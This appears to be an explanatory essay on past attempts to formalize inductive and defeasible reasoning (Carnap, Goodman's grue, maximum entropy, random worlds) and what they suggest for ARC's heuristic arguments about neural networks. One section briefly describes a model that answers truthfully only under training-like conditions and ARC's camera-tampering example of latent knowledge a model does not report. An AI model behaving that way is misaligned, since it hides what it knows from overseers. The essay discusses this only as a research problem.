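# Past attempts to formalize inductive and defeasible reasoning, and what they suggest about heuristic arguments for neural networks

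## What does it mean to formalize reasoning that can turn out wrong?

In inductive and defeasible reasoning, true premises support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Doctors reason this way when they diagnose an illness from symptoms, and judges do when they decide a case from the facts the two parties present. Formalizing such reasoning means stating rules for it so exactly that two people, or a computer, applying them to the same premises would reach the same result.

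Since the 1940s, philosophers, logicians and AI researchers have tried to formalize reasoning that can turn out wrong. Two philosophers of science, Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel, worked on different parts of the problem. Carnap tried to calculate from logical form how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and Hempel asked when a statistical law explains a single event. Around 1980, AI researchers began building logics in which a new premise can cancel an old conclusion. Other theorists looked for ways to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody had proved or refuted. The most recent attempt comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that published its first proposal in 2022. ARC wants to explain and predict the behavior of neural networks, the programs behind today's AI systems, using what it calls heuristic arguments. The older attempts all met difficulties,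 and ARC's prospects depend partly on whether neural networks raise the same ones.

### Three kinds of reasoning

Reasoning is deductive when the truth of the premises guarantees the truth of the conclusion. For example, if the keys are in the coat or the bag, and they are not in the coat, it follows that they are in the bag. Inductive reasoning goes from observed cases to unobserved ones. For example, if the bus has come late on each of the last ten Mondays, it will probably come late next Monday. An eleventh late bus would strengthen the prediction, but no number of late buses would make it certain.

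In defeasible reasoning, a person draws a conclusion that is reasonable given what they know but that they may have to withdraw after learning more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) gives the stock example of a bird called Tweety. Birds usually fly, so someone who hears only that Tweety is a bird may conclude that Tweety flies. If they then learn that Tweety is a penguin, they should withdraw the conclusion, even though both of the original premises are still true.

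The last two kinds overlap, since news of a changed timetable would defeat the prediction about the bus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, recent authors mostly reserve the term "defeasible" for generalizations with exceptions, like the one about birds, and leave out scientific induction. The wider sense, which covers any conclusion that might be withdrawn, better suits a comparison of Carnap with ARC, because the narrow sense would exclude induction, Carnap's subject.

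Deduction differs from defeasible reasoning in being monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. A deductive conclusion holds in every possible situation in which the premises hold. An extra premise can only rule out some of those situations, so the conclusion still holds in the rest. A defeasible conclusion need hold only in nearly all the situations that fit the premises, or in the most normal of them, so an extra premise can leave only situations in which it fails. Most birds fly, so from "Tweety is a bird" we can defeasibly conclude that Tweety flies. If we add "Tweety is a penguin", that conclusion no longer follows, because few if any penguins fly. A logic in which adding a premise can remove a conclusion is called nonmonotonic; the default logic of 1980 is a well-known example.

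A reasoner may withdraw a conclusion after learning new facts or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, after analyzing more closely the information already at hand. Most research on nonmonotonic logic has dealt with new facts, but in mathematics closer analysis often overturns a conclusion. For example, someone may judge 391 to be prime because no small number seems to divide it, and then notice that 17 times 23 is 391, which already followed from the rules of arithmetic.

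### Probability in one example

Probability lets support come in degrees. Suppose a commuter keeps a diary for 100 days. It rained on 30 of them, the road jammed on 40, and both happened on 24. Picking a day at random, the probability of a jam is 0.4. The conditional probability of a jam given rain, written P(jam | rain), is the share of rainy days that had a jam:

P(jam | rain) = P(jam and rain) / P(rain) = 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8.

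Two events are independent when learning that one happened doesn't change the probability of the other. In that case, the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities. Rain and jams in the diary are not independent. If they were, we would expect both on 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of the days, or 12 days, but the diary has 24.

The expectation of a quantity, written E, is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. If a jam adds 20 minutes and a clear road adds none, the expected delay is 0.4 × 20 = 8 minutes. The same notation works for events. Let X be 1 on rainy days and 0 on dry ones, and let Y be 1 on days with a jam and 0 otherwise. Then E[X] = 0.3 and E[Y] = 0.4. XY is 1 only when both happen, so E[XY] = 0.24. If rain and jams were independent, E[XY] would equal E[X]E[Y], which is 0.12.

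Suppose the commuter recorded the 30 and the 40 but not which days had both. A reader of the diary who doesn't know whether rain affects traffic can still guess 12 by treating the two as independent until there is a reason to relate them. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) named this default in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* and built ARC's program on it. The guess is defeasible, since learning that wet roads cause accidents would be a reason to raise it.

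A conditional probability can rise or fall as conditions are added. Rain raises the probability of a traffic jam from 0.4 to 0.8, but if five of the rainy days were Sundays and none of those five had a jam, the probability given rain and Sunday is zero. People agree on this arithmetic but dispute where the numbers should come from when nobody has kept a record. The axioms of probability don't settle this because, as Branden Fitelson observes in the encyclopedia article *Inductive Logic*, they fix the mathematical properties of probabilities and leave their interpretation and application open.

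### Formal proof as the model

Deduction has been formalized successfully, and the later projects aimed to repeat that success. A formal proof system has a language, which determines which strings of symbols count as statements, and rules of inference, which determine what follows from what. It also has a way to check a claimed proof in a reasonable amount of time. Each line of a formal proof must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by one of the rules, so a program can check the proof line by line without understanding the subject, even if the proof took a mathematician years to find. Christiano and colleagues describe such a checker as an efficient program that takes in a statement and a purported proof and returns "true", "false" or "no verdict".

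First-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", is also complete, meaning that its rules can derive everything that follows from a set of premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* contrasts this with induction, which has no comprehensive theory and no agreed set of rules.

A formalization of fallible reasoning needs the same things as a formalization of proof: a language, a rule that fixes what follows (or how strongly), and a practical way to check. But two features of proof do not carry over. Deductive rules must never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Defeasible rules are allowed to, so they need some other measure of correctness. A single defeasible argument also does not settle a question the way a proof does. If Alice has a reason to believe a claim and Bob has a reason to doubt it, the system must weigh the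 two together. This is why the heuristic estimator, the program that Christiano and colleagues want in place of a proof checker, takes in a set of arguments and returns a best guess.

### Carnap's standard for a good formalization

Carnap proposed a standard for judging such rules in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He called replacing a vague concept with a more exact one "explication", and he listed four requirements for the replacement.

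- Similarity: people should be able to use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one. Carnap allowed considerable differences. Biologists stopped counting whales as fish, against common usage, because the narrower concept served them better.
- Exactness: explicit rules should govern the new concept's use. Carnap did not define exactness itself, and later wrote that the new concept need only be more precise than the old.
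- Fruitfulness: the new concept should figure in many general statements, which means empirical laws in the sciences and theorems in logic.
- Simplicity: this ranks last, and decides between candidates that do equally well on the other three.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* illustrates the method with the word "planet". In 2006 the International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass to be nearly round, and has cleared the neighborhood of its orbit. Of the nine accepted planets, only Pluto failed to meet the definition. Astronomers accepted a little less similarity to the old usage to get a usable rule.

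An exact and simple rule can also fail to measure what it was meant to measure. Under one such rule, an argument is strong whenever the statement "if the premises are true, so is the conclusion" is probable. *Inductive Logic* repeats a counterexample from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. The premise is that a man in Cleveland is 1,999 years and 11 months old and in good health, and the conclusion is that no man will live to be 2,000. The if-then statement is highly probable, but only because the conclusion is highly probable whatever the premise. The premise counts against the conclusion. Skyrms instead used the conditional probability of the conclusion given the premises, which nearly all inductive logicians, including Carnap, have accepted as the measure of support.

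All four criteria are matters of degree, and according to *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Carnap, no explication is ever the single correct one. Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that to replace an ordinary concept with an exact one is "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many philosophical problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language, and that more precise language exposes the confusion. Strawson's objection is serious for anyone who wants to understand how people ordinarily judge evidence, but it matters much less to someone who wants a tool for making better estimates. Carnap came to describe his own work as such a tool. *Philosophy as Conceptual Engineering* (French 2015) quotes his 1966 remark that inductive logic is there "precisely to improve our guesses", by rules that are themselves open to replacement.

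### Neural networks and heuristic arguments

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights, rather than on instructions written by a programmer. An image or a piece of text enters as a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to each sum (a common choice turns negative values into zero), and passes the results to the next layer. During training, an algorithm called gradient descent makes many small changes to the weights, each intended to reduce the network's error on a set of examples. The largest networks have trillions of weights. Anyone with the file can read every weight, but nobody can explain in any detail why the network produces correct answers.

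Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that the language model GPT-5.6 solves a high proportion of random mathematics problems generated from a simple recipe. But the only way to find out what proportion is to run the model and count. In mathematics and physics, by contrast, people have eventually explained essentially every surprising result of a computation.

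Counting how often a model behaves well on some cases is a poor guide to how it will behave on different ones. For instance, a model might answer truthfully only in conditions that resemble training and still score perfectly on the training examples. People also want to learn what a network represents internally but does not report. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) recounts ARC's earlier thought experiment in which a model learns to predict the footage from a bank's security camera. When a burglar tampers with the camera, the model correctly predicts that the footage will look normal, but its internal calculations may contain the information that the footage no longer shows what is happening in the bank. ARC calls the problem of extracting such information "eliciting latent knowledge".

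ARC intends heuristic arguments to provide the missing explanations. Such an argument proceeds deductively from the network's weights, but presumes that two quantities are independent when it can't establish how they are related. It produces an estimate of some feature of the network's behavior, such as its average error, without relying on test runs. The estimate changes if someone later finds a relation that the argument left out.

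This is the same kind of defeasible reasoning as in the example of the number 391. We already have all the weights, and we revise a conclusion by working out more of their consequences. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts that individual arguments will fail, but its position in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* is that for each failure there is a more sophisticated argument that would account for it. Christiano and colleagues use the word "defeasible" and take the proof checker as their model, but they do not discuss Carnap or the nonmonotonic logics, so any comparison with those programs comes from outside their work.

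### Five tests

Carnap wrote his criteria for single concepts. Whole systems of rules, some of them meant to run on computers, call for more specific questions.

1. Does the system give one answer? Two people who start from the same premises should end with the same conclusions or the same number. Some of the logics of the 1980s allow several incompatible sets of conclusions from one set of premises, and sometimes none.

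2. Is the answer independent of wording? Describing the same situation in another vocabulary should change nothing. A rule that divides belief equally among the listed possibilities fails here. For a ball that may be red, blue or green, it makes red one-third likely if the list names all three colors, and one-half likely if the list reads "red" and "not red".

3. Does it revise correctly? New information should overturn the conclusions it bears on and leave the others alone. The news that Tweety is a penguin should cancel the conclusion that Tweety flies, but hardly the conclusion that Tweety has wings. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished evidence for the opposite conclusion, a rebutting defeater, from evidence that the usual link between premises and conclusion is broken in the case at hand, an undercutting defeater. A good system has to respond to both.

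4. Can a person or a machine compute the answer at reasonable cost? A definition may pick out the right answer and provide no practical way to find it. Carnap's list has no such requirement, since his simplicity concerns how people define a concept and not the labor of applying it.

5. Did anyone use it? This is close to Carnap's fruitfulness, but it asks about practice: whether people solved problems with the system that they could not solve as well without it. ARC has a plain rival to beat, which is to run the network on many random inputs and take the average.

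## Can the support evidence gives a hypothesis be calculated from logical form?

Carnap thought the support that evidence gives a hypothesis could be calculated from logical form, and he spent most of his time from 1942 until his death in 1970 working out how. The idea goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who in 1921 described a logical relation between premises and conclusions that falls short of proof. Carnap wanted an inductive logic that would measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how close a hypothesis comes to following deductively from the evidence.

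Carnap (1953), in *Inductive Logic and Science*, distinguished this number from a frequency. When a statistician gives a certain die a probability of 0.158 of landing on one, the statement describes the die, and anyone can test it by throwing the die many times. But if rain tomorrow is given a probability of 1/5 on the evidence of certain weather observations, neither rain nor a dry day would prove the 1/5 right or wrong. Carnap concluded that this second statement is a logical one about how the evidence bears on the hypothesis, and that a person who knows the rules can establish it without observing the weather. He thought that finding a new law takes intuition and luck, and that inductive logic starts only after somebody has proposed one.

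### Weighing the possible cases

Carnap's *On Inductive Logic* (1945) begins the construction with a simple artificial language. Suppose the language has one predicate, F, read as "is white", and names for three swans, 1, 2 and 3. A state description specifies whether each swan is white. There are eight state descriptions (2 × 2 × 2), and each is one complete way the world could be, as far as this language can express. A structure description specifies only how many swans are white, so there are four.

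Next comes a measure, m. It gives each state description a positive weight, and the eight weights add up to 1. The measure of any other statement is the total weight of the state descriptions in which it is true. The confirmation function c, which gives the degree to which evidence e supports hypothesis h, then follows by division:

c(h, e) = m(h and e) / m(e).

This is an ordinary conditional probability. It is 1 if e entails h and 0 if e rules h out. Otherwise it depends on the weights. Carnap compared two ways of setting them. One gives equal weight to every state description. The other, which he called m*, gives equal weight to every structure description and then divides each structure description's weight evenly among its state descriptions.

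| White swans | State descriptions | Weight of each if state descriptions are equal | Weight of each under m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Suppose swans 1 and 2 are white. Two state descriptions fit this evidence, one in which all three swans are white and one in which only swan 3 is not. If all state descriptions have equal weight, the probability that swan 3 is white is (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/8) = 1/2, the same as before anyone had looked at a swan. Equal weights make the swans' colors independent, so observing one swan can't change the prediction for another. Carnap worked out the case of 101 individuals, 100 of which have been examined. The probability that the last one has F is 1/2, whether 100, 50 or none of the others have it.

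Under m*, the same evidence gives (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4. The probability that the next swan is white rises from 1/2 with no evidence to 2/3 after one white swan and 3/4 after two. This happens because m* divides the quarter for "two white" among three state descriptions but gives the whole quarter for "all white" to one, so a uniform world starts with more weight than a mixed one. The Stanford Encyclopedia supplement *Inductive Logic*, by Hannes Leitgeb and André Carus, calls this an inductive bias toward uniformity. Carnap offered it as a replacement for the old metaphysical principle that nature is uniform.

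Carnap thought it beyond serious dispute that the weights should be symmetrical, meaning that they stay the same when the names of two individuals are exchanged. For example, evidence that mentions neither swan 3 nor swan 4 cannot favor one over the other. He had no such argument for giving structure descriptions equal weight, because they differ conspicuously in their logical features. He wrote that only the consequences of m* could justify choosing it. He also rejected the general principle of indifference, which divides belief equally among the possibilities, because it leads to contradictions. By 1953 he was defending a limited version of the principle, arguing that if the evidence is symmetrical with respect to several hypotheses, calling them equally probable only states that symmetry. Branden Fitelson's *Inductive Logic* objects that nobody can tell whether evidence favors a hypothesis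 without already having a measure of support, which is what the construction was meant to supply.

It is also questionable whether c measures support at all. In the example, the evidence raised the probability from 1/2 to 3/4, and c is the 3/4, not the increase. Fitelson imagines a man, Fred Fox, who has taken birth control pills for a year. That premise makes it practically certain that he is not pregnant, but the pills don't make it any more likely. Karl Popper made this objection in 1954, and in 1962 Carnap acknowledged that a measure of support should reflect whether the evidence raises the probability. The objection applies more to Carnap's terminology than to his method, because both the final probability and the increase are calculated from the same m.

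### Larger languages

With two predicates, F and G, there are four kinds of individual: those with both, those with only F, those with only G, and those with neither. In general, p predicates give k = 2^p kinds. If n individuals have been observed and n_i of them belonged to kind i, m* gives the next individual a probability of (n_i + 1) / (n + k) of belonging to kind i. Before any observations, broader properties therefore have higher probabilities. "F or G" covers three of the four kinds and has probability 3/4, while "F and G" has probability 1/4. Laplace's older rule started every property at 1/2, which is inconsistent because "F and G", "F without G" and "not F" exclude one another, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.

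Since k depends on the number of predicates, the answer depends on the vocabulary, and this became one of the most serious objections to the program. Brute-force calculation also quickly becomes impractical, since seven predicates and three individuals already give more than two million state descriptions. Carnap found a shorter procedure, but most of his results covered only languages of simple properties. Relations between individuals needed mathematics that did not yet exist, and in 1953 he was still deferring work on measured quantities such as temperature. The system also gives every logical truth a probability of 1 whatever the evidence, so it cannot represent uncertainty about an unproved theorem.

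### The λ-continuum

In *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952) Carnap replaced the single function with a whole family. The probability that the next individual belongs to kind i became

(n_i + λ/k) / (n + λ),

where λ is a number from zero to infinity that the user chooses. We can think of λ as a number of imaginary observations, spread evenly over the k kinds and added to the n real ones. Take two kinds, white and not white, and two white swans:

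- λ = 0 gives 2/2 = 1. The prediction is simply the observed frequency, so a couple of white swans make the next one certain to be white. Carnap found this hardly acceptable.
- λ = k, which here is 2, gives 3/4, the same as m*.
- λ = infinity gives 1/2 forever, the same as equal weights on state descriptions.

For any finite λ, enough real observations make the effect of λ on the probability negligible. If 80 of 100 observed swans are white, the probability that the next one is white is 0.79 with λ = 2 and 0.65 with λ = 100. If 8,000 of 10,000 are white, both values of λ give 0.80.

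The Cambridge philosopher W. E. Johnson found this formula before Carnap. He published the symmetry requirement in 1924, and *Johnson's "Sufficientness" Postulate* (Zabell, 1984) identifies a characterization of the same family in his posthumous 1932 article. According to Leitgeb and Carus, Carnap had taken notes on the symmetry passage in Johnson's book but had evidently forgotten it by the late 1940s.

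Johnson's result derives the formula from two assumptions. The first, symmetry, is that it doesn't matter which individuals we observed or in what order. The second, the sufficientness postulate, is that the probability that the next individual belongs to kind i depends only on n_i and n, and not on how the remaining observations divide among the other kinds. Suppose there are at least three kinds, and the same function f gives this probability for each of them. For a fixed n, the values of f across the kinds must sum to 1. If one observation moves from the second kind to the first, the sum is still 1, so the increase in f for the first kind must equal the decrease for the second. This holds whatever the first two counts are, because a third kind can absorb the rest of the observations. Each extra observation must therefore add the same amount to f, so f is linear in n_i. Symmetry then fixes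 how the slope shrinks as n grows, and only λ remains free.

With only two kinds, there is no third to absorb the rest, so the argument fails. This is why Jeff Paris, a mathematician at Manchester, states the result for languages with at least two predicates. The derivation is an achievement because it replaces a formula that looks arbitrary with assumptions people can consider and reject.

Some people reject the sufficientness postulate because it treats all kinds as equally unlike one another. After seeing many orange birds of some species, we would expect a red one more than a blue one, but the formula gives red and blue the same probability if nobody has seen either. In his last papers, Carnap added parameters for the similarity of properties such as colors. Fitelson judges that no system of this type has handled analogy successfully.

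### Laws with probability zero

Suppose there are N swans, and all n observed so far are white. Under m*, the next swan is white with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), the one after that with probability (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on up to the last. When we multiply these fractions, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, and the probability that all N swans are white comes out as

(n + 1) / (N + 1).

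After 1,000 white swans, the next is white with a probability of about 99.9 percent. But if there are a million swans, the probability that all of them are white is about 0.1 percent. If there are infinitely many, it is zero, however many white swans anyone has seen. The same is true for every other value of λ above zero.

Carnap replied that we rarely need the probability of a law. An engineer who relies on the laws of mechanics to build a bridge only needs them to hold for that bridge, not without exception throughout space and time. Carnap called the probability that the next case obeys a law its "instance confirmation", and this does approach 1 as favorable cases accumulate. His account works well for the engineer but much less well for a physicist who thinks that a law is probably true, and Leitgeb and Carus still count the zero probability of laws among the better-known problems with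 the system.

From 1966 on, the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka published systems that instead give general statements about which kinds exist some weight of their own. In a simple version, we might reserve 1/10 for "all swans are white" and 1/10 for "no swan is white", and distribute the other 8/10 as m* does. After 100 white swans and no others, "all swans are white" has a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8/101), or about 0.93, even in an infinite domain, though one black swan would reduce it to zero.

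Hintikka's repair works, but the user has to decide how much probability to reserve for laws. It also conflicts with the sufficientness postulate, because its predictions depend on how many different kinds have turned up. Zabell showed in *Confirming universal generalizations* (1996) that the λ-continuum follows mathematically from the postulate, so anyone who wants laws to have a positive probability has to weaken the postulate.

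### Who chooses λ?

No logical argument determines the value of λ. A small value works well in a world where nearly everything is of one kind, and a large value works well where the kinds are evenly mixed, but a person who already knew which world they lived in would have little need for the method. Carnap conceded that no value is best in advance, and wrote in 1952 that a person may change inductive methods "just as he changes a saw or an automobile". He later preferred to choose a value based on general principles rather than particular experiences, but he did not claim that the principles left only one option.

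Many critics saw this as giving up. Fitelson reports a consensus that the project does not look very promising by Carnap's own standards. Groves (2015), in *Let's Reappraise Carnapian Inductive Logic!*, defends the project by denying that Carnap was ever looking for the one correct system. On this reading, Carnap wanted to give people exact ways to state their inductive assumptions, and always treated the choice of assumptions as a practical question. French similarly describes him as looking for a solution that was good enough.

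That may well be the right reading of Carnap, but it makes his project considerably less ambitious. Two people who share a language and all their evidence can still assign different probabilities. After eight white swans out of ten, the probability that the next swan is white is 0.75 with λ = 2 and 0.53 with λ = 100. Fitelson proposes to make this dependence explicit by defining evidential support relative to a chosen probability model, much as velocity is defined relative to a frame of reference. The chosen model then determines the degree of support mathematically, but logic does not determine which model to choose.

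### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 Hilary Putnam argued that no choice of weights could do everything the program required. Suppose the individuals come in a fixed order, and some pattern that a computer could generate holds among them, such as "white at every prime-numbered position". Putnam held that an adequate method should eventually learn any such pattern, so that from some point on it gives each next case a probability above 1/2. The method should also be computable, or nobody could use it. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), sets out the proof that no method meets both conditions.

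For any computable method of assigning probabilities, there is a computable sequence of white and non-white swans in which the method never gives more than 1/2 to what actually comes next. The first swan is non-white if the method gives a probability above 1/2 to its being white, and white otherwise. Each later swan is chosen by the same rule, after the method has been given the earlier swans as evidence. The sequence is computable because the method is.

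The recipe, applied to m*, produces a simple sequence in which white and non-white swans alternate, a pattern that a user of m* would never notice. The probability that the next swan is white starts at 1/2, so the first swan is white. It rises to 2/3, so the second is not. With one of each it returns to 1/2, so the third is white, and then it rises to 3/5, so the fourth is not.

Carnap answered that his published systems deliberately left out order. For ordered individuals, he was willing to consider laws in which each case depends on a fixed number of the cases just before it, such as alternation. He dismissed the prime-number pattern because no physicist would take such a law seriously. This is a fair point about physics, but the proof still applies, because a computable system that could learn alternation would have a defeating sequence of its own.

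Putnam thought that scientists escape the problem by accepting the first hypothesis anyone has proposed that fits all the data so far, and keeping it until it fails. If somebody ever proposes the true pattern, this method will settle on it. Sterkenburg replies that the method only works because something outside it supplies the hypotheses. No program can list all the computable patterns and nothing else, so if we count the supply of hypotheses as part of the method, it too is either uncomputable or unable to detect some pattern. And if hypotheses may come from outside, a probabilistic method can use them just as well. Putnam's argument therefore counts against every computable method of prediction, not only Carnap's.

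The mathematician Ray Solomonoff instead gave up computability. In 1964, starting from Carnap's c, he posed induction as the problem of predicting the next symbol in a long sequence. In the form that Leonid Levin made precise in 1970, a universal computer, one that can run any program, receives coin flips as input. The probability of a sequence is the chance that the computer's output begins with it. The flips produce a given program of L binary digits with probability 1/2^L, so sequences with short programs, such as strict alternation, get far more weight than patternless ones. If a sequence follows a computable pattern, the predictions converge to that pattern.

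Nobody can calculate these probabilities. Running more programs for longer gives estimates of a sequence's probability that rise toward the true value, but there is no general way to tell how close they are, because a program that seems to have stopped printing may still print more. A prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, so estimates of it can rise or fall as the calculation continues. Sterkenburg argues that Putnam's argument therefore applies again, even to methods that we can only approximate. The choice of universal computer also affects early predictions, much as λ does in Carnap's system.

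### What survived

Statisticians adopted much of Carnap's mathematics but understood its purpose differently. His symmetry requirement is the same as exchangeability, which the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had introduced by 1931. De Finetti proved that anyone whose probabilities for an endless series of observations don't depend on the order of the observations is reasoning as if they were tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, with some opinion about which biases are likely. Using m* means treating every bias as equally likely. The other values of λ correspond to other opinions about the bias. Statisticians call these opinions symmetric Dirichlet priors and use them routinely in Bayesian statistics, which starts from prior probabilities and revises them on the data. Carnap thought reason required symmetry of anyone who had not yet learned anything about the individuals, whereas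 de Finetti considered it a judgment that a person might or might not make about some particular data.

Johnson's postulate has a similar history. *Sufficientness Postulates for Gibbs-Type Priors and Hierarchical Generalizations* (Bacallado, Battiston and colleagues, 2017) reviews versions of it for models more flexible than Johnson's, and *On Johnson's "sufficientness" postulates for features-sampling models* (2021) looks for further versions. Statisticians use such postulates to choose a prior by deciding what its predictions should depend on.

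Logicians developed pure inductive logic. They write down principles that a rational starting probability might obey, work out which probability functions satisfy them, and leave the choice among them open. Paris found, for example, that the seemingly harmless sufficientness postulate implies new and "somewhat inexplicable" identities and independencies between statements.

They have also found that no probability function can satisfy every attractive principle, because some of the principles conflict. Groves discusses a case that the philosopher Wesley Salmon raised against Carnap. It seems reasonable that separate events should be logically independent, so that learning about one gives us no evidence about another until we have learned how the world works. It also seems reasonable that seeing a white swan should raise the probability that the next one is white. Giving all state descriptions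 equal weight satisfies the first principle but violates the second, while m* does the reverse.

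## Why do formal inductive methods give different answers in different languages?

Suppose a bag contains red, blue and green balls. Someone draws two, putting each one back, and both are red. Under Carnap's rule with λ = k, the probability that the next ball is red is (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 3/4 if the language divides colors into red and not red, and (2 + 1)/(2 + 3) = 3/5 if it divides them into red, blue and green. This is called representation dependence, because the draws and the rule are the same in both cases but the answer changes with the vocabulary used to describe the problem.

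The answers still differ when λ is the same in both languages. With λ = 2 they are 3/4 and 2/3, because the rule divides its imaginary observations evenly among the kinds, so red gets half of them in one language and a third in the other. More evidence brings the answers closer together in this example. After 100 red balls and no others, the rule with λ = k gives 0.990 and 0.981. But Nelson Goodman found a case in which more evidence makes the disagreement worse.

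### Green and grue

Goodman complained in a 1946 note, *A Query on Confirmation*, that the definitions of confirmation offered by Carnap, Hempel and others did not address a basic problem. His later and best-known version of the problem uses the word "grue". For a chosen future date t, an object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before t, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before t. No object has to change color to be grue.

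1. Every emerald observed so far is green.
2. All of those observations took place before t, so every emerald observed so far is also grue.
3. The rule "all observed emeralds are F, so the next one is probably F" applies to "grue" as well as it does to "green".
4. Now take an emerald that nobody observes until after t. If we put "green" in the rule, it is probably green. If we put "grue" in the rule, it is probably grue, which for this emerald means blue.

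After 100 green emeralds observed before t, Carnap's m* gives the next one a probability of 101/102 of being green if the language has the predicate "green", and the same probability of being grue if the language has "grue" instead. Each further green emerald observed before t raises both probabilities.

The objection that "grue" mentions a date and "green" does not holds only in a language that starts with "green" and "blue". Goodman showed this by defining "bleen" as blue if observed before t and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if observed before t and bleen otherwise, so in that language "green" mentions a date and "grue" does not. Lecture notes by Speaks (2006), *Goodman’s new riddle of induction*, list two other common replies, restricting how predicates may be defined and excluding unnatural properties. Both need a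 standard that the form of the sentences does not provide. The encyclopedia article *Goodman, Nelson Henry* reaches the same conclusion, and adds that a method that does not restrict predicates in this way may support any hypothesis on any evidence.

Goodman proposed preferring "better entrenched" predicates, those that people have used most often in past predictions. This explains why we choose "green", but it makes good induction depend on the history of a language and offers little help to anyone starting a new science with new terms.

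### A cube of unknown size

With the colored balls, we could insist on the most detailed list of colors available, but no such list exists for continuous quantities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides between 1 and 3 centimeters, and we know nothing else about them. How probable is it that the next cube has a side of 2 centimeters or less?

- If we spread probability evenly over the length of the side, the answer is 1/2.
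- The area of a face lies between 1 and 9 square centimeters, and a side of 2 gives an area of 4. Spreading probability evenly over areas gives 3/8.
- The volume lies between 1 and 27 cubic centimeters, and a side of 2 gives a volume of 8. Spreading probability evenly over volumes gives 7/26, or about 0.27.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed a partial remedy. We first decide which changes of description should make no difference, then look for a distribution that those changes leave unchanged. Spreading probability evenly over the logarithm of the side gives a probability of 0.63 whether we work with lengths, areas or volumes, because squaring or cubing a number only multiplies its logarithm by 2 or 3. But the remedy works only after we have chosen the descriptions. If we instead record how far each side exceeds 1 centimeter, the quantity starts at zero, where the logarithm is undefined.

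### Maximum entropy

Jaynes is better known for the principle of maximum entropy, which extends the idea of indifference to cases where we do know something. The input is a set of constraints on probabilities, and usually many distributions satisfy them. The entropy of a distribution is

H = −Σ p log p,

summed over the possibilities. It is largest when all the possibilities are equally probable and zero when one of them is certain. The principle selects the distribution with the highest entropy among those that satisfy the constraints, on the ground that it adds the least information to what we were told.

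Maximum entropy handles irrelevant information well. It treats two propositions as independent if no constraint connects them, so learning about one doesn't change conclusions about the other. For example, if the only constraints are the commuter's probabilities for rain and for jams, it gives the two together a probability of 0.12, as the presumption of independence did.

The answer also depends on vocabulary. The computer scientists Halpern and Koller give two simple cases in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*. If a language has only the word "colorful" and we know nothing about an object, maximum entropy gives a probability of 1/2 that the object is colorful. If "colorful" means "red, blue or green" and the language has a separate yes-or-no statement for each color, there are eight equally likely combinations. Only one has no color, so the probability is 7/8.

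In the other case, we are told that half of all birds fly, but nothing about how common birds are. The terms "bird" and "flies" allow four combinations, and the method gives an arbitrary object a probability of 1/2 of being a bird. The terms "bird" and "flying bird" allow only three, since every flying bird is a bird, and the probability rises to 2/3.

### Random worlds

*From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) presents a method that accepts much richer information: a knowledge base that can combine ordinary logical statements, facts about individuals ("Eric has jaundice") and approximate statistics ("about 80 percent of patients with jaundice have hepatitis"). A default like "birds typically fly" becomes the statistic that the proportion of birds that fly is approximately 1.

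The method gives equal weight to every possible world, meaning every way of assigning the properties and relations in the vocabulary to a population of N individuals. The degree of belief in a statement is the fraction of worlds where it is true, among those that fit the knowledge base. Since the population size is usually unknown, the method lets N grow without limit, and then shrinks the margin of error allowed by "approximately" to zero. The output is the limit of this fraction, if the limit exists.

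For Eric the answer is 0.8, and it stays 0.8 if we add that Tom has hepatitis or that Eric is tall. If we add that Eric is a hospital patient and that 40 percent of hospital patients are over 60, the probability that Eric has hepatitis and is over 60 is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. More specific information also takes precedence, so the method implies that Tweety the penguin doesn't fly. Earlier systems needed special rules to get such results, but here they all follow from counting worlds.

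Bacchus and colleagues also relate their method to maximum entropy. If the vocabulary describes only properties of single individuals, the number of worlds with a given set of proportions grows roughly as e^(NH), where N is the number of individuals and H is the entropy of those proportions. Among 100 swans, for example, there is one way for all to be white and about 10^29 ways for exactly 50 to be white. As N grows, nearly all the worlds that fit the knowledge base have proportions close to the highest-entropy proportions it allows. Suppose we know only that a tenth of animals are birds and that a fifth of birds are black. In nearly all the worlds that fit, about half of the animals that aren't birds are black, so an arbitrary animal is black with probability 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.47.

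Random worlds therefore has the same difficulty with vocabulary. Dividing "not white" into "red" and "blue" lowers the probability of "white" from 1/2 to 1/3. Some answers don't depend on the language. If half of birds fly and Tweety is a bird, the probability that Tweety flies is 1/2 in both of the bird vocabularies above. The method is more reliable when the knowledge base contains the relevant statistics than when the method has to supply a number of its own.

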